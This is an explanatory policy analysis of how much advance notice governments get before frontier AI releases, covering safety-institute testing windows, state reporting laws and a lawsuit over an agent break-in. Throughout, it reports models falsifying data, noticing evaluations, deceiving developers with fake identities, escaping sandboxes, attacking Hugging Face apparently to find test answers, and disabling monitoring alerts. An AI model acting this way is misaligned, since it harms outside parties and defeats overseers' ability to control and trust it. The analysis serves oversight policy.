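The White House has no plans to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official who spoke to Axios on August 3 said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

There is a decent case for keeping some of this secret. A developer that knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could learn which hacking skills worry the NSA and how well it can measure them. Officials also need to change the test as models improve, which is faster if they don't have to rewrite a public rule each time. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues for much more openness but gives some support to this point. De Mooy writes that a fixed computation threshold is easy to publish,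 but developers can plan their training to stay under it, and later training that uses little computation can change what a model does without crossing it.

These reasons justify secrecy about the test much better than secrecy about the procedure. Knowing when the 30 days begin would not help anyone cheat on a hacking benchmark. De Mooy notes that the start, the grounds for an extension and the consequences of running out of time are all undefined. American export controls already treat the two differently. For decades the government has published the thresholds that determine whether a company needs to comply, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

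De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Developers would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The government could report how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, without publishing any test questions.

Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts but want it to disclose the standards, structure and operational details. They also argue that rules known only to the largest developers help those developers against smaller rivals,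 and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own. The competition argument seems sound, though the advantage is hard to measure. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

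The secrecy matters less if developers can really refuse to take part, because a company that dislikes the rules can then stay out and the lack of an appeal does it little harm. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers cannot refuse, because the export controls on Anthropic in June were an implicit threat to everyone else. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by June 26. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, while saying that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

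This is a strong argument about the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist until August. The administration may have written the framework to replace that kind of improvised pressure with something more predictable, or it may have made the pressure permanent. A reader of the text could probably tell which, and this is the best reason to publish it.

The critics also want different things, but publication alone would not satisfy either the Center for American Progress or Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. The center would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure and court review. Aguirre told reporters when Trump signed the order that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government must be able to block dangerous releases.

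On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names the Commerce and Treasury departments among the defendants. According to TechRadar, the group wants the framework's terms, the names of participants and the contracts behind the arrangement. In a motion filed with the complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order faster processing of its requests. No outlet seems to have reported a ruling by early December.

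### No announced reviews by December

The White House still had not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner found the same on October 13. No amendment to the order or the framework appears to have become public since. Neither the government nor any developer seems to have announced a completed review under the framework. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but it announced this on July 21, before the framework was ready.

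Reviews may well have happened in private, since nobody is required to announce them. De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Without a named model and two dates, outsiders can't check whether developers use the full 30 days or whether a review has ever changed a release.

The longest delay made public since August was a company's own decision. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic said on November 30 it would hold back its latest model for six weeks. Its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model, and chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, a restriction similar to one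 the framework may impose. But the company attributed both measures to its own testing, and Johnson's report does not mention the framework. The delay is 12 days longer than the government's maximum review window, so a full federal review could fit inside it if Anthropic has asked for one.

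## How long safety institutes get to test models before release

Government testers examined unreleased models well before the 30-day window existed. CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain test these models under their own arrangements with developers, who decide how much time to allow. In the few cases where the length of testing is public, outside testers had a week or less.

### What developers have promised

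Five American developers have testing agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before a model is public, assessments after release, and research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

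The two older agreements changed in the same round. A spokesperson told Axios that they "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), and NIST attributed the changes to directives from the Commerce Secretary and to Trump's AI Action Plan. *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted that the administration did not disclose the details or any controls it might impose on a model that tested badly, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI now have to give CAISI more time than they did in 2024.

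As in 2024, NIST announced no minimum number of days. NIST says the loose drafting is a strength because it lets CAISI respond quickly as AI advances. That is reasonable for a small office in a fast-moving field, but under the public terms, a developer could keep its promise by handing over a model a few days before launch.

CAISI is not in a strong position to ask for more. The agreements are voluntary and the centre has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it that standing, but none had passed by May. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became director that spring but lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware describes the five signatories as all the major American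 frontier laboratories, though Meta is not among them.

The Commerce Secretary had already made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing before the May agreements. Four weeks after those agreements, Executive Order 14409 assigned the new 30-day review to other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to work CAISI was already doing. Public information doesn't show whether a developer will now have to support two federal tests of the same model or whether the agencies will share one.

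AISI also depends on voluntary access to models, which leading developers have given it before release, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Stan adds that Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. This funding pays for staff and computing power but gives AISI no right to test a model, and most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies.

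### The days on record

Most of what outsiders know about testing periods comes from system cards, which the developers write. The table's two entries for 2025 come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which records how long testing lasted but not which version the testers had or whether the results changed anything. The entries for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table includes Apollo Research, a private evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, for comparison.

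| Model | Tester | Time before release | Version tested | Reported effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | External evaluators | 1 week | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | 1 week or less | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | No duration given, only "a limited amount of testing time" | Not specified | None |
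| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final, with visible reasoning for 2 days | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | AISI | 0 days | No access | None possible |
| Over 40 evaluations up to May 2026, some after release | CAISI | Not published | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Not published |

This evidence is limited and may not be typical. Charnock and colleagues mention that some recent evaluators had more time, but still conclude that outside testers generally get days rather than weeks.

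No entry shows that a government finding delayed a release. This is only weak evidence that the tests have no effect, because a developer can quietly fix a problem before it writes the system card. The one fairly clear case of testers changing something comes from NIST (2025), which reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements after CAISI and AISI jointly evaluated their models. But a developer of a hosted model can also make such improvements after launch, so they don't show that testing before release was necessary.

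The last row is unlikely to be filled in soon. On June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations internally and share them with other agencies. The White House finished its framework in August, but it is unclear whether the pause ended then.

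Federal officials get as much warning as they did before the pause, but the pause makes that warning harder for anyone else to use or check, including the companies that have to repair their software. It also leaves developers' system cards as the main public account of what government testers find. OpenAI included some unflattering results from AISI in its card, but as far as the public terms show, it had no obligation to CAISI or AISI to publish anything.

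### What testers can do in three days

Three days is enough to run an existing test many times. Apollo tested Astra in six scenarios, including a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of that task, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing.

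If a behaviour never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 20,000 runs, this limit is 0.015%, or about one run in 6,700.

The limit applies only to that scenario, and only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Another 20,000 runs would not have helped much, because Apollo needed a more convincing scenario, which takes people time to build.

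Tests of hacking ability can also take a long time to run. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser without their guidance. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the real product's protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Together the two runs took 41 hours, more than half of a three-day window, not counting any time to repeat the test or check the results. An institute can run many attempts in parallel, but it can't correct a mistake in the set-up until someone notices it.

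### One to three weeks

Charnock and colleagues find that testers with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses. They can use standard attacks and public benchmarks, and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually lack the time to design new tests, build custom software that helps the model perform at its best, or repeat failed tests. The main danger is a false negative, in which testers miss a dangerous ability.

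AISI had a limited period to test Astra, though the number of days is unknown. In that time, it built a new test around supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

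When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. These included inventing identities to deceive software developers and making useful contributions first to win their trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. This is useful to know before a launch because it suggests that clear instructions prevent most, but not all, of this behaviour.

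AISI had not worked out why Astra attacked. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result is much less worrying. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI released the model.

AISI also ran out of time while testing whether people could monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning. It completed four simpler tests. One measured the difficulty, expressed in minutes, of maths problems that Astra could solve half the time without writing out any reasoning. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. AISI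 could not complete the tests of Astra as an agent carrying out long tasks with tools, and it did not directly test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

OpenAI's own tests found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and the company released the model with additional monitoring. British officials therefore had to rely on OpenAI's results on launch day for the question that mattered most in practice, which is the kind of dependence early access is supposed to reduce.

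Short testing periods usually leave no time to develop new methods, but AISI could have built most of its new test before it received Astra, because it based the test on attacks that other models had recently made on real software projects. If so, preparation can make up for some of the missing days. OpenAI similarly notes that the four private companies that tried to break Astra's safeguards had worked on several earlier launches and already knew its policies and systems. Preparation works best for dangers that testers already expect, and helps less with an ability nobody has seen before.

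### A month, and the people to use it

The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is about as long as the whole American review window. In that time, testers can design a test for a particular model, find the test's faults and run it again. With four weeks to test Astra, AISI might have finished its agent tests and found out whether the attacks depended on spotting the simulation.

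A month of testing before release requires the developer's staff to support the testers, and it may delay the launch. If the developer avoids a delay by handing over an earlier version, the results may not describe the model it releases. Changing the number of days would not remove this problem. A sensible compromise would give testers an early version for most of the month and the near-final one for the last week, so that they could repeat their most important tests. This would mean more work for both sides, and CAISI's public terms do not require it.

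Testers can save some time if they have better access to the model. With ordinary access, they send the model prompts and read its answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a prompt 1% of the time. Testers would need about 9,500 samples to estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points. If the developer also reveals the probability that the model assigns to each possible word, testers can read the rate from a single query. The saving is smaller for longer answers, but Charnock and colleagues agree that this access gives reliable results from fewer samples.

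Other kinds of access take more time to use because they require skilled people and several rounds of work. Testers who can retrain the model on their own data can look for abilities that its safety training has hidden, and those who can inspect its internal activity may find behaviour they would miss by only asking it questions. Such access is also riskier for the developer, since a leak could expose its designs or show attackers how to get around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each tester can see.

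Testing a version without safeguards is probably the most valuable of these for a government that wants warning. CAISI often gets such versions, but it is not public whether AISI had one for Astra.

Neither institute appears to have published how many people it assigns to a model, so any estimate of staffing needs is rough. If CAISI did most of its 40 evaluations after the first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. If each had lasted four weeks, it would have had about two in progress at any time. That seems manageable, and CAISI can borrow evaluators from other agencies, but developers do not space out their launches. News that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests came six days after OpenAI released Astra. An institute that wants a month with every important model needs enough staff and computing power for the busiest weeks.

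Adding staff cannot fully make up for a short testing period. Twenty testers can try more attacks in a week than five can, but they still need the first results before they know which tests to fix or extend.

### When Washington asked to go first

Kelly (2026) reported on September 9, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release evaluation for the first time with Mythos 5.1. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not explained the decision. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

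One possible reason was an accident in July, when Mythos 5 used fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI test. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But some outside testing continued. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes how an external partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach.

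A government request is the better explanation for Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos 5.1. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. It cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico's sources thought Anthropic had complied so far. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the Mythos 5.1 restrictions to the White House's September request.

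The administration official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI tested Astra before its launch and was also allowed to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had likewise restricted to selected American organisations. This is hard to reconcile with the stated policy unless American agencies had already finished with those models. If they did test Astra first, that might help explain why AISI was short of time, but nobody involved has said so.

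RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the request extended an idea already in Executive Order 14409, which provides for the US government to preview a model before any other trusted partner gets it. In September the White House treated AISI as one of those partners, although a year earlier the two institutes had been evaluating models together.

A government might reasonably want to test a model and fix its own systems before other testers get access, because every additional tester is another place from which the model or its results could leak. But testing in turn takes longer than testing in parallel. If American agencies took their full 30 days and AISI then took 20 business days, the two reviews would last about 58 days, and AISI's would begin when trusted partners got the model. GPT-5.6 spent only 13 days with partners before its public release, so AISI would have had less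 than half the time it needed. The 63 days between Mythos Preview's partner release and the public release of Fable 5 would have given AISI enough time, with about five weeks to spare, but partners would already have had the model while AISI was testing it.

The White House reversed its position within weeks. On October 11, The Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI without upsetting the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher, the change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and covered Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

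Butcher called the reversal a big win for Britain. It restored the earlier arrangement, under which the companies may share their models with AISI but do not have to. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the episode had raised fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. The reversal does not prevent another request, and it came too late for early access to Mythos 5.1, which American organisations had already had for at least a month.

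## State laws that require reports at or after release

CAISI and AISI see unreleased models only when developers agree to share them. Three American states have passed laws that require some reporting, but mostly when a developer releases a model or after the model has caused harm. California's law is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) covers the same three states.

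### The report California requires at release

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU, California does not require developers to notify the government that a model above the threshold exists.

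The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Brookings, a think tank, describes the report as due before release. The report covers basic facts such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all of this in a system card, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out. The leading developers were already publishing system cards.

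Officials get no earlier copy of the report, so they get no advance notice of deployment, though they may get some before public release. The statute counts making a model available to a third party as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to trusted partners therefore probably counted, and Anthropic published the model's system card that day, 63 days before the public got Fable 5. With GPT-5.6, a report published at the start of the partner stage would have come 13 days before the public release.

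Officials also have no chance to check beforehand whether the report is complete. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). After the release of GPT-6 Astra, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini (2026) reported this complaint 11 days after the release in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but any penalty would come long after launch.

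### Summaries of internal use

SB 53 is most likely to give advance notice through its requirement that large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates responses to disasters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reports that the summaries are due every three months. The statute also lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

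A summary is more likely to arrive before a model's release if the developer uses the model internally for longer. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely 42 days before partners received it and 105 days before the public release of Fable 5. If summaries were due every three months (about 91 days), on dates unrelated to the company's release plans, the chance of a due date falling within those 42 days was about 46% (42/91). At least one would have fallen within the 105 days before the public release. For example, a summary sent on March 31 would have reached the office seven days before the partner release and 70 days before the public one.

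These dates show only when a summary could arrive. The law does not specify what a summary must include about the models, so a developer might describe its internal use in general terms and never mention a new system. The duty also covers only assessments the developer has made. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic sent one about Mythos Preview, or whether state officials would have recognised it as a warning.

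### Incident deadlines

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most of the definition requires serious harm. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The statute sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

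A fourth kind of incident, which need not involve a victim, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. In one test, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it did, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Without this exception, the developers that tested most would file the most reports, and the office might struggle to pick out the serious ones.

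The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The last item could alert officials to an unreleased model. The office or the attorney general may share the report with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Neither has to, so a report might not reach the federal agencies that test models.

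New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require developers to file disclosures with the state, publish risk management documents and report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them. The act originally differed considerably from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, and the sponsor negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026.

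Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It is the first of the three laws to require independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the due date for the audits and published safety frameworks, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Incident reports go to a state agency and the attorney general. Like California, Illinois allows 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

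| Law | In force | Time to report an incident | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred (as described in December 2025) |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |

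The start of the reporting period can matter as much as its length. The entry for New York is based on *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), which was written before the final amendments. If the 72 hours run from a determination, a developer could investigate for two weeks before reaching one and still report on time. Illinois's wording, set out in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), leaves less room for this because a developer will usually have a reasonable belief well before it finishes investigating.

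None of these deadlines depends on a release date. If OpenAI had discovered an incident on the day it gave GPT-5.6 to partners, California would have allowed it to report as late as two days after the public release. A 72-hour deadline would have required the report at least ten days before that release. An incident report can also warn officials about the next model, since the same problem may well recur in a more capable successor.

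### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first major test of these rules was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well agents running on its models could hack, with the models' usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the test's answers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November.

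Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

It is harder to establish when governments found out. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account gives no dates. The European lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a blog post. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53, the state's main law on frontier models, therefore did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

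KQED says this is because the law covers only incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason explains most of the outcome, but it omits the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. The second is less certain, because the exception covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exception did not apply, but the state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

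In early October, OpenAI disclosed something closer to the fourth kind: agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes this disclosure, citing the state's complaint. Ordinary internal use is not an evaluation, so the exception would not apply. Whether OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services is unknown, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

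Even if the Hugging Face break-in had qualified, California's deadline would probably not have made OpenAI report it any sooner. If OpenAI learned of the attack on July 16, it would have had until July 31 to report it, ten days after it told the public. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell officials by July 19, two days before it told the public.

A shorter deadline also doesn't help while the developer is unaware of the problem. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If this is true, better monitoring could have produced a warning weeks earlier, a larger gain than any change to the deadline could have achieved.

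The July 21 announcement warned officials about a future model, though no law required the warning. According to KQED, OpenAI blamed several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unnamed model that it had not yet released. If the unnamed model was an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which seems plausible, officials and the public had 44 days of notice before Astra's release on September 3, two weeks longer than the maximum federal review window. They received this notice, which included evidence of what the model could do, only because the model had already helped attack another company.

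Officials may not learn of such incidents. When KQED reported on the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no escapes, or may have chosen not to disclose any.

### Attempts to widen the reporting duty

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under that wording, which did not require a death. Wiener told KQED after the attack that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September, according to Pho, he said Newsom should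 have gone with the original draft.

In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The gap in incident reporting does not seem to have closed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still listed getting the government sufficient information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

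Axios reported that the state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face, and that the White House's August framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. New York and Illinois will give developers less time to report from January, but the shorter deadlines will not apply to incidents outside the laws' definitions.

### California's lawsuit

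California has since tried to get the information through the courts. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the attack, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law requires the attack to count as a critical safety incident.

California alleges in its complaint that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, that there were similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation,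 according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing further cases. No court has tested either side's account.

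The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count does not show how serious those cases were, and many may have been trivial. But incidents during testing are the most likely to involve unreleased models, so officials could have learned about upcoming models from the details. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

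## From notice to government action

California went to court over incidents that were already months old. The other arrangements can give officials earlier notice, but none lets them delay a release while they examine the model.

| Arrangement | Typical lead time | What officials receive | Can they delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Possibly months, though the report on a model's risks may arrive on release day | An estimate of training computation, later a safety framework and a model report | Not during an examination. The Commission can order restrictions once an evaluation has raised serious concern |
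| American review window | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, with no minimum and no announced case | The model itself | No |
| Testing by safety institutes | A week or less in the few recorded cases | The model, sometimes with reduced safeguards | No |
| State laws | None guaranteed | Reports published at release, confidential summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | No |

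In June 2026 the US government used an export-control letter to force two Anthropic models off the market. It also made an informal request that kept an OpenAI model from the public for 13 days.

### How much notice is enough

Notice gives officials enough time only if

lead time ≥ testing time + decision time + action time

Testing time runs from the day officials get the model until they have a finding they can act on. Decision time ends when someone with authority chooses a response, and action time is how long that response takes to work.

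Suppose testers need four weeks, officials decide in a day, and the developer can fix or withdraw the model in another day. The total is 30 days, which just fits the American window. If banks and power companies instead have to repair their software, and this takes 45 days, the total rises to 74 days. If the developer gave officials the full 30 days and followed with a 13-day partner stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the public would get the model 31 days before the repairs were finished. With a 63-day partner stage, like the one between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the repairs would be finished 19 days before the public release.

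The sum slightly overstates the time needed, because operators can start repairs before testing ends. It also doesn't reflect that a shortfall is more serious for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after release.

Officials who have enough time to act may still lack the power to do so. An official with 90 days' notice but no authority over the release can only warn people and ask the developer for help.

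### The actions open to officials

| Action | Legal basis | Time to start it | Time for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the developer | None needed | Hours | Hours or days, if the developer agrees |
| Warning to infrastructure operators | None needed | Hours | As long as repairs take, often weeks or months |
| Export-control letter | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | About a day for Fable 5 | Under five hours for Fable 5 |
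| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Not tried on a model | Not tried on a model |
| EU order to restrict or withdraw a model | Article 93 of the AI Act | After an evaluation | No public case |

Government requests to developers can work well while relations are good. A few weeks before Fable 5 came out, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said Anthropic complied quickly. Warnings are as easy to give as requests, but the Wall Street banks that Treasury Secretary Bessent warned in April still had to find and fix their own flaws.

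The export-control letter is the strongest tool American officials have used so far. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

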